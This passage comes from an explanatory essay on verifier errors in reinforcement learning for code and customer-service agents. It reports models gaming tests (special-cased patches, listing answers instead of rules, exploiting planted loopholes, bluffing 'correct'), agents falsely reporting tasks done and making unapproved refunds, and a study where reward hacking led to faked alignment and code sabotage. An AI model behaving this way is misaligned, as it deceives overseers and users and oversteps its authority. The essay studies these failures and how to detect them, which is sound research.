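Take the harder date function, which reads forty styles of date and which the model writes correctly in 2% of attempts. Suppose the tests pass every correct function and also 5% of the wrong ones. In 1,000 attempts, 20 functions are correct and 980 are wrong, and 49 of the wrong ones pass. The tests therefore accept 69 functions, of which only 20, or 29%, are correct. In general,

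share of accepted programs that are correct = p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the chance that an attempt is correct and f is the false-accept rate.

More attempts don't change this share. After 10,000 attempts, the retailer has 200 correct functions and 490 wrong ones that pass the same tests. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, credits Stroebl and colleagues (2024) with showing that false accepts put a ceiling on this kind of search that no amount of computing power can raise. Stricter tests can raise it. At a false-accept rate of 0.1%, about 95% of the accepted functions are correct.

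The share also depends on how hard the task is for the model:

| Chance that an attempt is correct | 5% false accepts | 1% false accepts | 0.1% false accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 2% | 29% | 67% | 95% |
| 0.2% | 4% | 17% | 67% |

Tests that are good enough for a task the model usually solves can be nearly useless for one it rarely solves. This is a problem for the argument about computing power, because those are the tasks where searching through many attempts is most valuable.

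In training, all 69 accepted functions earn the same reward, although 49 of them are wrong. If each wrong function contains a different mistake, their reward is spread over 49 mistakes, while the 20 correct functions all reinforce a sound method. If all 49 use the same trick, training reinforces that trick more than the sound method.

### How wrong programs pass

Models have found several ways to pass tests without solving the problem. A program can treat the tested inputs as special cases, or detect that a test is running and behave differently. It can also interfere with the scoring, for example by overwriting the tests or ending the run before one fails. Many wrong programs pass without any trick, because nobody tested the case they get wrong.

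It is hard to measure how easily a real test suite can be passed without solving the problem, because the result depends on who is trying. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with tests. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, tried to write patches (changes to the code) that would pass the tests without solving the problem. Rajan then ran each passing patch beside the project's own fix to confirm that the two behaved differently. Sonnet 4 produced such patches for 22.4% of the tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so for 57.8%. For example, one patch set certain security options only for the file names that appeared in the test.

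These figures count tasks with at least one known leak, so they are not f in the formula above. The attackers were also trying to cheat, and some of their patches differed from the real fix only in cases that the problem description didn't mention. With Sonnet 5.5, the difference appeared in a case that the description did mention on 21.8% of the tasks.

Rajan also looked for wrong fixes that had entered training data without such an attack. The developers of an open coding agent had trained it on solutions that passed their tests. In a sample of 873 solutions that differed from the original fix, an AI reviewer classified 6.9% as wrong. One of these checked for the random numbers used in the test and returned stored answers from a table.

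### Random errors and exploitable errors

Suppose a verifier reverses 10% of its results at random. A correct function then earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.1. The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.8, but the policy can't make errors in its favor more likely, so writing correct functions is still its best strategy. Now suppose the verifier accepts any function containing a particular comment. If the policy can solve 60% of the problems, it earns an average of 0.6 by solving them and 1 by including the comment.

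Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested random errors on short Python problems with a Qwen model of 8 billion parameters. They gave each group of attempts a set probability of having all its test results reversed, which reverses the sign of every advantage in that group. At 20%, four updates in five push the right way and one pushes the opposite way, so the average push is 60% as strong. The final score stayed within 1 percentage point of training without errors, though a loss of nearly 3 points was within the range of uncertainty. At 40%, the score fell substantially. The pattern of errors also mattered. Reversing 10% of individual attempts or test results lowered the best scores by about 3 to 5 points, though most of these comparisons rested on one or two runs.

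In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues trained two small models to add and subtract decimals. Their verifier also accepted any answer containing a chosen word, so its errors followed a pattern that a policy could learn. When the word was "Certainly", the models started their answers with it and mostly reasoned correctly, but they stopped improving early because nearly every attempt earned the reward. When the word was "python", they wrote what looked like a program and then made up its output. For one of these comparisons, *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi's (2026) survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports final accuracies of 85.6% with an exact verifier, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python".

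Egashira and colleagues found that the damage depended largely on how often the behaviour appeared at the start and whether answers that showed it tended to be right. The verifier's initial error rate was a poor predictor of the damage. A verifier that accepted answers slightly too high or slightly too low held the models back, but one that accepted errors in only one direction did more damage, even though it made fewer errors at first.

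Wrongly rejecting correct answers did less harm. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer in English. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, while the OLMo model inserted repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic.

The errors in real test suites can fall between random and exploitable. Zhang trained two versions of a Qwen coding model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 short Python problems. One version used the original tests, about three per problem, and the other used about a hundred extra tests per problem. Everything else was the same, and each version ran five times for 400 steps. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, and about half of the 2,821 rewarded false accepts were judged in an audit to be truly wrong code. Yet on new problems, the model trained on the original tests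 finished only 0.20 points behind the one trained with the extra tests.

The leaky tests seem to have done no harm because there was little to learn from the wrong programs. The untrained model already made the same mistakes, and training did not make them more common. In the largest category of mistakes, all 55 wrong programs were different. This is good evidence that leaky tests can be harmless, but Zhang's models were small, the problems were short and the training was brief.

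Training can reinforce a trick even if it is rare at first. In *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), researchers at the training company Prime Intellect asked a small Llama model for stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded the word "Tuesday". The word appeared in 0.16% of the stories at first and in 47.7% after 100 training steps. A story can include "Tuesday" and still be good, so nothing else in the reward discouraged it. In the arithmetic experiments, by contrast, rare habits that usually led to wrong answers disappeared.

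### Listing the trains

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) uses logic puzzles about trains to show that a verifier can cause cheating. Each puzzle describes the cars of several trains and gives each train's direction. The model has to find a rule that explains the directions, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car", and write it as a short logic program. An obvious verifier runs the program and checks whether it gives every train the right direction. But a program that just lists the eastbound trains ("train 0 goes east, train 3 goes east") also passes.

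The researchers checked each answer a second time after renaming the trains and cars, which breaks a list of names but not a real rule. GPT-5-mini produced no such lists at its low reasoning setting, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Some of GPT-5's answers looked like rules but named particular cars. Older models without RLVR training, such as GPT-4o, produced none.

Helff and colleagues trained two copies of the same model and changed only the verifier, because different models vary in too many ways besides RLVR for a comparison between them to establish the cause. With the obvious verifier, which did no renaming, a gap between the reward and the score on renamed trains opened midway through training and kept growing. With renaming built into the verifier, the gap stayed near zero. The experiment covers only one kind of puzzle, but it shows that the verifier caused the gap and that a simple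 change to the check can prevent it.

Across all models, most of the shortcuts were on difficult puzzles, with 458 in the harder half of the levels and 40 in the easier half. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in text games where they had planted loopholes, such as a hidden file containing the solution. Twelve models exploited a loophole in 17.2% of runs on average, and in a separate test, five of them generally did so more often as the games got harder. An explicit ban on hacking reduced the rate but did not eliminate it.

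### When the reward rises and correctness falls

Researchers can usually measure the quality of a model's answers only with another imperfect check. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where a computer can calculate the true score exactly. An access-control program allows or blocks a request based on ten features, such as the user's role, and a language model has to say which features decided the outcome. Because there are only ten features, the computer can find every smallest set that would have been enough to decide it.

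The researchers then trained a model with 4 billion parameters on flawed versions of this score. One version checked only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision. Since citing extra features never breaks that condition, the model learned to cite almost everything. One answer from late in training listed eight features when three had decided the case. The flawed score reached 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact score instead raised the true score to 0.871.

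Another version rewarded the right decision and ignored the reasons. The model got the decision right in almost every attempt, so the rewards within a group were usually equal, and 137 of the 150 training steps taught it nothing. An accurate check can be useless if it covers only the easy part of the task. Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the main result with other models and settings. The flawed score did harm every time, but the amount of harm varied too much to predict. They describe verifiers for mathematics and code as exact, but the leaks in SWE-bench Verified contradict this.

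Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out mathematically when this pattern occurs. Suppose the tests accept 50% of a policy's programs at first and 60% later. If the wrong share of accepted programs grows from 10% to 30%, the share of all programs that are correct falls from 45% to 42%, even though the reward has risen. Correctness falls whenever the loss from the growing wrong share outweighs the gain from more acceptances. This can reinforce itself, because wrong programs have more influence on the next update when they make up more of the accepted programs.

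They also prove that no alarm based only on the training record can detect the problem. The same verifier could be used in two cases, one where every program it accepts is right and one where some are wrong. It would give the same rewards in both, so training would proceed identically and leave the same record. Reading the programs or running new tests could still detect the problem, because that adds information about correctness. Moya and colleagues use such audits of some accepted answers to correct the updates. In their language-model experiment, correctness had been falling as the reward rose, and the correction reversed the fall.

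### Following instructions to the letter

The same gap appears when developers train a model to follow instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required keyword. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) give an example from DeepSeek V4 Pro in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*. Three AI judges gave the model's answer to a request for an explanation an average score of 9.33 out of 10. When the request also required exactly five numbers, the model replied only "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which met the requirement but scored 2.00 for quality.

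Yoon and colleagues then trained five versions of small models on such checks. The average score for meeting the requirements rose from 26.98 to 44.93 out of 100, while the quality of the answers fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. When they added a small bonus for replies that were likely answers to the request itself according to the original model, quality held at 4.59, but the score for meeting requirements reached only 34.64. An AI judge scored quality, so the exact figures call for some caution, but the failure is clear without a judge when a reply is just five digits and explains nothing.

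### Rewards that teach bluffing

A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else encourages guessing. A model with a 10% chance of being right averages 0.1 by guessing and 0 by answering "I don't know." If developers subtract a point for each wrong answer, the same guess averages 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, and guessing scores better than "I don't know" only when the chance of being right is above 50%. Subtracting three points instead raises that threshold to 75%.

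Bluffing is harder to remove when a checker can confirm only one of the possible answers. Suppose a model has to say whether a program is correct. If it answers "buggy", it can supply an input on which the program fails, and a computer can confirm the failure. But no finite set of tests can confirm that the program has no bugs. If the model is rewarded for answering "correct" whenever the tests pass, it will also be rewarded when the tests miss a bug.

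Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied when training leads to bluffing. In their simplest rule, a model remains honest if

p × r > b

where p is how often its attempts to demonstrate a bug succeed, r is the reward for a success and b is the reward for an unchecked "correct". One of their coding models started with a success rate of 73.5%. If both rewards are 1, an honest attempt on a buggy program earns 0.735 on average and a bluff earns 1, so training favours the bluff. Raising the reward for a demonstrated bug above 1.36 tips the balance the other way.

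The experimenters tested the rule on logic problems, school mathematics and code, using two models for the code, and no run above the threshold ended in widespread bluffing. In some runs just below it, the model also stayed honest, because training improved its ability to find bugs before bluffing became widespread. But when the reward was so generous that honest attempts earned three times as much as bluffs on average, both coding models made the opposite error and called about half of the correct programs buggy. The experimenters deliberately did not check answers of "correct", and a developer who ran good tests on every program would leave less room for bluffing.

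### Cheating that spreads beyond code

A model that learns to cheat on coding tests may also behave badly in other situations, which is a larger risk than poor programming. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat, either in synthetic documents or in its prompts, and then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training environments. The model learned to cheat. In situations where cheating on tests could gain it nothing, it also faked agreement with its training, cooperated with malicious people and tried to sabotage code when it worked as a coding agent.

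Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in similar conversations, but it still misbehaved in agentic tasks, where a model acts through tools. Three remedies worked: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and describing the cheating as acceptable in the training prompts. With the third remedy, the model still learned to cheat, but it did not develop the wider misconduct.

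That last result suggests that the harm came partly from the model learning that it was breaking the rules. If so, an ordinary leak in a test suite may not have the same effect. Zhang points out that the false accepts in the experiment on Python problems look like honest attempts rather than cheating, though that experiment did not test for wider misconduct. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave the model information about cheating, so their work shows what can happen after a model learns to cheat but is weaker evidence of how often models will learn to.

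### Is code that passes good code?

Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved. According to Rajan's summary, at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. Some tests required details that the task never mentioned. This rate does not apply to all 500 problems in the benchmark, because OpenAI chose ones that o3 had struggled with.

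The fault appears to be widespread. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) reports a larger audit, covering 2,265 tasks in SWE-Gym, a collection used for training. For each suspicious test, AI agents wrote a different fix that followed the task description, and the auditors ran it. They concluded that the tests rejected a valid fix in 1,091 tasks, or 48%, and two families of models agreed on 963 of those. False rejections usually slow training more than they distort it, as the arithmetic experiments showed. But if a test requires an exact error message that the task never gives, a model can pass only by guessing the message or remembering it from the original project.

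A project's maintainers may also reject code that passes every test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked open-source maintainers to judge patches written by AI agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. METR does not treat this as a fundamental limit on the agents' abilities, because the agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human programmer would.

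The coding company Cognition built a benchmark, FrontierCode, to test whether a project's maintainer would accept a model's code. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source developers created tasks from their own projects, spent over 40 hours on each task and defined what they would accept. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that the grading combines hidden tests with a maintainer's rubric covering correct behaviour, clean style and the project's conventions. Cognition released version 2.0 in October 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 49.1% for Fable 5.2, the highest in its comparison.

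OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* reports that the best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro, which is scored by tests alone, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The lower score on FrontierCode shows that "the tests pass" and "a maintainer would accept this" are different targets, but it does not prove that models are worse at style than at correctness, because the two benchmarks use different tasks. The maintainer's standard includes matters of taste and takes far more work to check, with 40 hours of expert work per task.

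### Repairing tests

Code has an advantage over tone when developers find a false accept. They can run the program on a new input and see it fail, then add that input to the tests. If a program must pass every test, adding one can never cause the check to accept a program that the old tests rejected, though a faulty new test can reject correct programs. A patch to a reward model can make it accept outputs that it used to reject.

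Language models often write tests that reject correct code. In Rajan's audit, 61.9% of the tests that a model wrote to catch wrong patches also failed on the project's own fix. Running each new test on both the wrong patch and the project's fix catches these mistakes. With that safeguard, Rajan's system produced a working test for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in one agent's training data. The safeguard requires a trusted fix, which a new problem won't have.

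Developers can also look for leaks before they train. Zhang sampled programs from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. This count predicted which problems would later reward wrong code, with a correlation of 0.80. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) similarly probes the verifier directly for outputs that it wrongly accepts. These audits catch leaks that the current model or the auditor can find, and the jump from 22.4% to 57.8% in Rajan's results suggests that a stronger model will find more.

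An occasional accurate check can prevent some of the damage. Egashira and colleagues replaced their faulty verifier with an exact one on every tenth step, and the models that had stopped improving mostly recovered. With the "python" loophole, this only slowed the collapse, and preventing it required the exact verifier on every second step.

Models do not always learn to cheat when the tests have a loophole, and how often they cheat also depends on the model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of planted exploit. The researchers tried many forms of reinforcement learning on Qwen 3 models, which learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. They then trained models on examples of cheating and tested them on other kinds of exploit. Without a prompt to cheat, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS model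 with 20 billion parameters still cheated in about 25% of cases, and a Qwen model with 32 billion did so in fewer than 5%.

Whether a model cheats also depends on how easy the loophole is to reach. A small Qwen 3 model learned to cheat within about 100 steps when its code could replace the function that ran the tests and the prompt mentioned that function's name. Experimenters then penalized solutions that a monitor flagged as suspected cheating. An accurate monitor stopped the cheating without harming the model's honest programming. Less accurate monitors still reduced cheating, but they also flagged some honest solutions, so the model learned less.

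Additional requirements can backfire if developers average separate scores instead of requiring a program to pass everything. Prime Intellect's researchers secretly rewarded the word "silver" in a writing exercise, then banned the letter "v". The ban should have discouraged "silver", but so many ordinary words contain a "v" that the visible task became very difficult, and the model turned to the hidden reward instead. In their experiments, the model hacked least on tasks of moderate difficulty, because it could still earn more by improving at the real task.

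### Proofs and specifications

Formal verification replaces a finite list of tests with a mathematical proof. A programmer writes a specification, an exact statement of what the program must do, and a proof checker such as Lean checks every step of a proof that the program meets it. For the date function, the specification might require that for every valid American date, the output contains the same day, month and year in the European order. A program that passes the tests by looking up twenty stored answers cannot meet this specification, so requiring a proof rules it out.

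A checker cannot detect whether the specification is what anyone wanted. Gupta and Joshi report that an audit of five benchmarks for formal proof produced 4,833 findings, including statements that were vacuously true and statements that no one could prove. A model can earn full marks with a valid proof of a vacuously true statement, even though the result is worthless. Michael Timbs, a software engineer, makes the same point about ordinary programs in *Why Software Is Not an Easily Verifiable Domain*. He argues that the hardest part of software is deciding what should exist, and that much of a specification emerges only while people build the system.

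Timbs's conclusion that reinforcement learning will not solve software engineering goes further than this point supports. A proof still removes a whole class of errors, and people can read a short specification more easily than a long program. But a function can be proven to meet its specification and still corrupt data. If some of the retailer's records already use the European order, a function that provably swaps the day and month in every record will turn 3 April into 4 March in those records.

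## Which parts of customer service can be checked, and which cannot?

The customer with the missing parcel now asks the retailer's AI agent for a refund. The customer is waiting for a $60 lamp that is twelve days late and a $40 kettle due tomorrow. The retailer's written policy allows refunds for parcels more than seven days late, as long as the customer confirms the refund first and the money goes back to the original card. The bank then takes up to ten working days to pay. The agent has to work out which order the customer means, look up the dates, ask for confirmation, issue the refund, close the support ticket and explain the wait to someone who is already annoyed.

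| Question | How a program can check it | What could slip through |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent refund the right order? | Compare the refund record with the expected one | Little, if the expected record is right |
| Did it leave everything else alone? | Compare the rest of the database | Effects outside the database |
| Did the policy allow the refund? | Count the days since the delivery date | An unfair or badly written policy |
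| Did the customer confirm first? | Look for an earlier "yes" | A "yes" to a different question |
| Did the reply mention the ten days? | Search for the words | "Up to ten working days, but probably tomorrow" |
| Was the reply patient and clear? | No direct check | |

The first three checks use only records and dates, so they can be about as reliable as the tests for the date function. Confirmation and the ten-day wait appear only in the conversation, where a program can find words more easily than it can interpret them. Still, the retailer knows how long refunds take, so whether a promise is false doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. There is no similar fact for judging whether a reply was patient.

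### How the tau-bench tests work

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built the best-known test of this kind of work at the AI company Sierra. It covers 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, and each one runs as follows:

1. A language model plays the customer. It follows instructions that the agent cannot see, which give the customer's identity, request and preferences.
2. The agent reads a written policy, talks to the customer and calls tools that look up or change records in a database.
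3. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one final state that the test's designers accept as correct.
4. If the customer needed particular facts, the program also searches the agent's replies for them.

The agent scores 1 if the database is correct and its replies include the required facts, and 0 otherwise. In one task, the customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper versions. If she can't do both the return and the exchange, she wants whichever saves more money, but she also wants to know how much each would save. The agent passes if it returns the bottle, changes nothing else and includes "54.04" and "41.64" in its replies. The simulated customer's instructions add, "You are in debt and sad today, but very brief." Whether the agent responds kindly to this doesn't affect its score.

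The comparison works only if each task has a single correct outcome. The designers rewrote the customers' instructions until they could find no ambiguity, and they ran each retail task more than 40 times to look for problems. This makes the scoring quick and objective, but it also leaves out disputes that a sensible employee could settle in several ways. The scores therefore measure the part of customer service that was easiest to check. Even there, Yao and colleagues say that a score of 1 may not be sufficient for success. An agent could break the policy by issuing a return without asking the customer to confirm, and still leave the database in exactly the right state.

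The test also introduced a measure of reliability. Programmers can try a hundred versions of a function and keep one that works, but a retailer can't treat refunds this way, because its customers would experience the failures. *τ-bench* therefore reports pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all of k tries:

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k), averaged over tasks

Here the agent succeeded on c of n tries, and C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k of those successes. If it handles the lamp refund correctly on 15 of 20 tries, its score is 75% for one try, 55% for two and 5% for eight. In 2024, GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks on one try, but about 25% on all eight tries.

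Later versions cover more kinds of work. *τ²-Bench* (2025) added a telecom company. *MUA-RL* (2025) explains that both the customer and the agent can use tools there, much as in real technical support. *τ-Knowledge* (2026) tests agents that have to work from unstructured knowledge.

### Scores and faults

The best models now do well on these tests. Claude Opus 4.6 had the top retail score, 91.9%, on AnotherWrapper's online tracker *tau-bench Retail* in August 2026. On the Japanese version of the tests in *J-tau* (2026), the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 81.6% on retail, 89.3% on airline and 98.2% on telecom tasks.

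But the way a test is built can change the results considerably. *J-tau* also reports scores on a second Japanese version, which gives the simulated customer different instructions. On that version's retail tasks, Kimi-K3 and the largest Qwen3.5 model both scored 69.0%. On *J-tau*'s own, Qwen scored 85.1% and Kimi 49.1%.

Some of the faults are in the answer keys. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known problems in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, such as incorrect answers and contradictory policies. Princeton also withdrew one agent's results from its leaderboard in December 2025 because, as *TAU-bench Airline* explains, the examples in that agent's prompt included tasks from the test.

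The simulated customer can make mistakes too. Human reviewers for *τ²-Bench* found customer errors in 40% of retail conversations and 47% of airline ones. Most were harmless, but 12% of retail conversations and 13% of airline ones contained an error that made success impossible. At that rate, even a perfect agent would score only about 88%. Errors that made success impossible appeared in 6% of telecom conversations, and *τ-Knowledge* found them in only 4 of 194.

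A simulated customer that makes no mistakes may still be too easy to serve. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customers in all 165 original tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The people wrote shorter messages, gave less information at once and complained more. About 15% of their messages were polite, compared with 49% when GPT-4o played the customer.

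Part of this gap may come from people playing the customer badly. In *CUEing User Simulators* (2026), agents on *τ²-Bench* succeeded with human customers 61% of the time, or 75% after the researchers excluded failures caused by the customer or the test. That correction makes sense for comparing agents, but real customers also make mistakes, such as forgetting their order numbers.

### Training on the state of the database

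Microsoft's ThinkingBox uses the same kind of check to test agents and to train them. Kundu (2026), in *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed*, writes that it grades agents "on the records they leave behind, not the sentences they generate". *One Success Isn't Reliability*, by Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), describes the benchmark's 507 tasks, which are set in five invented companies, including a shop, a hotel chain and a car insurer. An attempt passes only if it passes every check, and a duplicate ticket or a change to the wrong record fails it.

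An agent's messages are not reliable evidence that it completed a task. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models. In 67% of them, the agent had changed at least one record, received no explicit error from its last tool call and ended with a normal closing message. In one conversation, an employee asked for more access to an internal system. The tool returned an error, but the agent told the employee that it had updated the access.

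Each model attempted each task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of its attempts. It solved 241 tasks every time and never solved 106 others. If it had a 66.5% chance of success on every task, it would almost certainly have solved none of them 20 times in a row. Kimi-K3 had a fairly similar average of 57.4%, but it solved only 68 tasks every time and failed all 20 attempts on only 31. Kimi would therefore look better to a company that could retry failed tasks, but Claude would look better if customers were waiting for the result.

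In October 2026, Microsoft and Hugging Face published an experiment that used the verdict as a reward. The researchers trained Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, with GRPO and gave each attempt 1 if every check passed and 0 otherwise. They first ran the untrained model on a larger set of tasks and kept 187 that it neither nearly always failed nor nearly always solved, to avoid groups with identical rewards. Training lasted 50 steps, each with 18 groups of eight attempts, or about 7,200 attempts in all. That is a tiny number beside R1-Zero's 5.3 million. PyTorchKR's *ThinkingBox-Training 공개* (2026), a detailed Korean account of the experiment, gives these results for the 507 benchmark tasks, none of which the model had trained on:

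| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts, out of 10,140 | 5,242 (51.7%) | 6,163 (60.8%) |
| Tasks solved on all 20 tries | 38 | 107 |
| Tasks solved at least once | 453 | 446 |

In Microsoft's *ThinkingBox* (2026), a model became much more reliable after training but did not solve a wider range of tasks. Yue and colleagues had found the same in mathematics. In one benchmark task, a traveller asks to move a $1,450 hotel booking from a suite to a cheaper room, which requires a manager's approval. Before training, the model made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts, refunded money, marked the ticket as solved and told the traveller that everything was done. After training, it did not change the booking or the payments in any of the 20 attempts.

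It is less certain how far the skill carries over. PyTorchKR points out that Microsoft's post describes the benchmark as covering different domains from the training tasks, but according to the notes published with the code, only the tasks are new and the domains are the same. Microsoft has not released the 187 tasks, so outsiders can't check which description is right. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) reports skills that carried over to other work after training in a simulated customer support company with 23 tools. The gains in the Microsoft experiment were also uneven. Success rose from 47.9% to 62.4% on the bank's internal support tasks but only from 64.0% to 67.9% on the retail tasks, where each figure has a standard error of about 4 points.

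The experiment did not measure most of what the retailer's customer would notice. On 477 of the 507 tasks, including all 98 retail tasks, the checks do not cover what the agent tells the customer. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could make the right change, describe it wrongly and still pass. For example, the trained model could refund the lamp, wrongly promise the money by tomorrow and get full marks. The researchers did not score patience or clarity before or after training, so we cannot tell from the higher success rate whether replies became kinder, became colder or stayed the same. The customers were also simulated and told to stay focused and patient.

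The check also takes the company's policy as given. In another ThinkingBox conversation, a customer demands a refund or a discount because a $745 stand mixer is 15 days late. The shop's policy offers regular customers 10% off, or $74.50, for such a delay. But the shop has labelled this customer a "bonus hunter", and the policy gives bonus hunters only information. The agent tells the customer that "late delivery compensation is not available for your account type". Li and colleagues list the attempt as a failure because the agent did not complete the resolution. But the refusal itself followed the policy, and a discount would have failed the check. A program can confirm that an agent followed such a rule, but not that the rule was fair or that the customer got an honest explanation of it.

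### What companies measure instead

For the rest of the conversation, a retailer would probably use measures it already collects, such as customer ratings, closed tickets and cases passed to a manager. In the hotel booking, these three measures would have favoured the 15 attempts that broke the policy over the five that followed it. The traveller got the cheaper room and the refund, so would probably have given a high rating, and the agent closed the ticket without passing the case to a manager. Nobody trained the model on these measures in this experiment, so the booking shows only that they would reward such behaviour, not that they caused it.

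**Satisfaction ratings.** Customers can rate only what they can see. If the agent refunds the kettle by mistake and warmly says the refund is on its way, the customer may give it five stars and discover the error a week later. Promising that the money will arrive tomorrow would also raise today's rating. An agent that can choose when to ask for a rating could ask only customers who already sound pleased. These examples are predictions from how ratings work. In the documented training case, OpenAI used thumbs-up feedback in GPT-4o, which probably contributed to the model's flattery.

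Human ratings and database checks often disagree. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, people rated 70.6% of the conversations that failed the automatic check as successful, and 33% of those that passed as unsuccessful or only partly successful. In such cases, the person may not have known about a wrong record, or the answer key may have been faulty or excluded a reasonable solution. The participants were playing a role and had no money at stake, so the percentages may not apply to real customers. Still, the two signals would often give a policy different rewards for the same conversation.

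**Cases closed.** The simplest way to close more cases is to close them before solving them. The agent could promise to look into the lamp, mark the ticket as solved and get credit for a second case when the customer writes again. This too is inferred from how the measure works, not a report of a policy that learned to do it. Counting reopened cases would catch some of this but miss customers who give up.

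A case can look closed when work remains, as in one ThinkingBox conversation. A simulated customer asked about the status of a complaint over a missing fitness tracker. The agent found the ticket and reported that it was open, the customer replied "Thanks, that solves it" and the agent ended the conversation. But the policy required the agent to put the ticket on hold while the carrier investigated, and the agent had not done so. The thanks are weak evidence of satisfaction, because the customer's instructions were to say that exact sentence when the agent had answered the question and asked nothing further.

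**Escalation rates.** Companies often want agents to pass fewer cases to human staff, who cost more. An agent can achieve this by solving more problems, but it can also hide the option to speak to a person, keep asking for details until the customer leaves, or approve requests it has no authority to approve. Only unauthorized approvals appeared in the hotel task, and the other two are again inferences. A database check catches unauthorized approvals well because the task's designers can specify when a case must go to a manager. It is less useful when a customer leaves in frustration, because the database may look the same as if the customer had never written.

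A retailer could ask another LLM to score each conversation for patience and clarity. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-5.1's ratings of an agent with ratings from the people who had talked to it. GPT-5.1 rated the agent higher than those people did, by 55% of the rating scale for human-likeness and 18% for overall quality.

GRPO uses only the differences between scores within a group, so a judge that added the same amount to every score would do no harm. But if the judge favours particular habits, the model can learn them, as when Ant Group's model learned to open its answers with compliments. In the refund conversation, the likely habits are apologising repeatedly and using the customer's first name. A judge that reads only the conversation also can't detect that the agent has refunded the wrong order.

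### Combining a check with a score

Since each signal covers what the other misses, a developer could reward both. The customer service experiments offer little evidence about how best to do this. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) trains agents in a simulated business to behave well at every turn, solve the problem by the end and keep operating costs low. These aims can conflict even without gaming, because a refund may solve the customer's problem but raise the company's costs. We can still calculate how the two kinds of reward interact in GRPO, and the examples below do this with invented scores.

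The simplest way to combine the two rewards is to add them with weights. If the check has a weight of 0.3 and tone a weight of 0.7, a failed refund with a tone score of 0.9 gets a reward of 0.63, while a correct refund with a tone score of 0.4 gets 0.58. Training would therefore reinforce the polite reply that failed to issue the refund over the less polite one that issued it. The developer can prevent this by weighting the check so that passing it adds more reward than the largest possible difference in tone.

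The check and the tone score can have equal weights but very unequal effects on training. Suppose half the attempts in a group pass the check, so the check scores, which are 0 or 1, have a standard deviation of 0.5. Suppose also that the tone scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the reward is the sum of the two scores, its standard deviation is √(0.25 + 0.01), or 0.51. Passing the check then raises an attempt's advantage by 1 ÷ 0.51 = 1.96, while a tone score 0.1 higher raises it by only 0.20. At this stage, the agent learns mainly to issue refunds correctly, and its tone changes slowly.

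When every attempt in a group passes, the check does not distinguish between them. The standard deviation of the rewards falls to 0.1, and the same improvement in tone now raises the advantage by 1.0, about five times as much as before. With a 50% success rate, fewer than 1% of groups of eight consist entirely of passes. At a 90% success rate 43% do, and at 99% it is 92%. So the better the agent becomes at refunds, the more its training depends on the tone score, including any bias the judge has toward flattery. Cutting the weight on tone to a hundredth of its value would hardly help in these groups, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which would shrink by the same factor.

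If the agent succeeds on only 10% of its attempts at a hard task, 43% of groups contain no success. In those groups, adding the tone score to the reward for passing the check trains the agent only to use a warmer tone when it fails. A gate avoids this by giving zero to any attempt that fails the check and adding the tone score only to attempts that pass. However, the agent then learns nothing from groups without a success, and it can learn about tone only from groups with at least two, which make up 19% of groups at this success rate. Corbitt used this kind of gate to fix the Hacker News titles.

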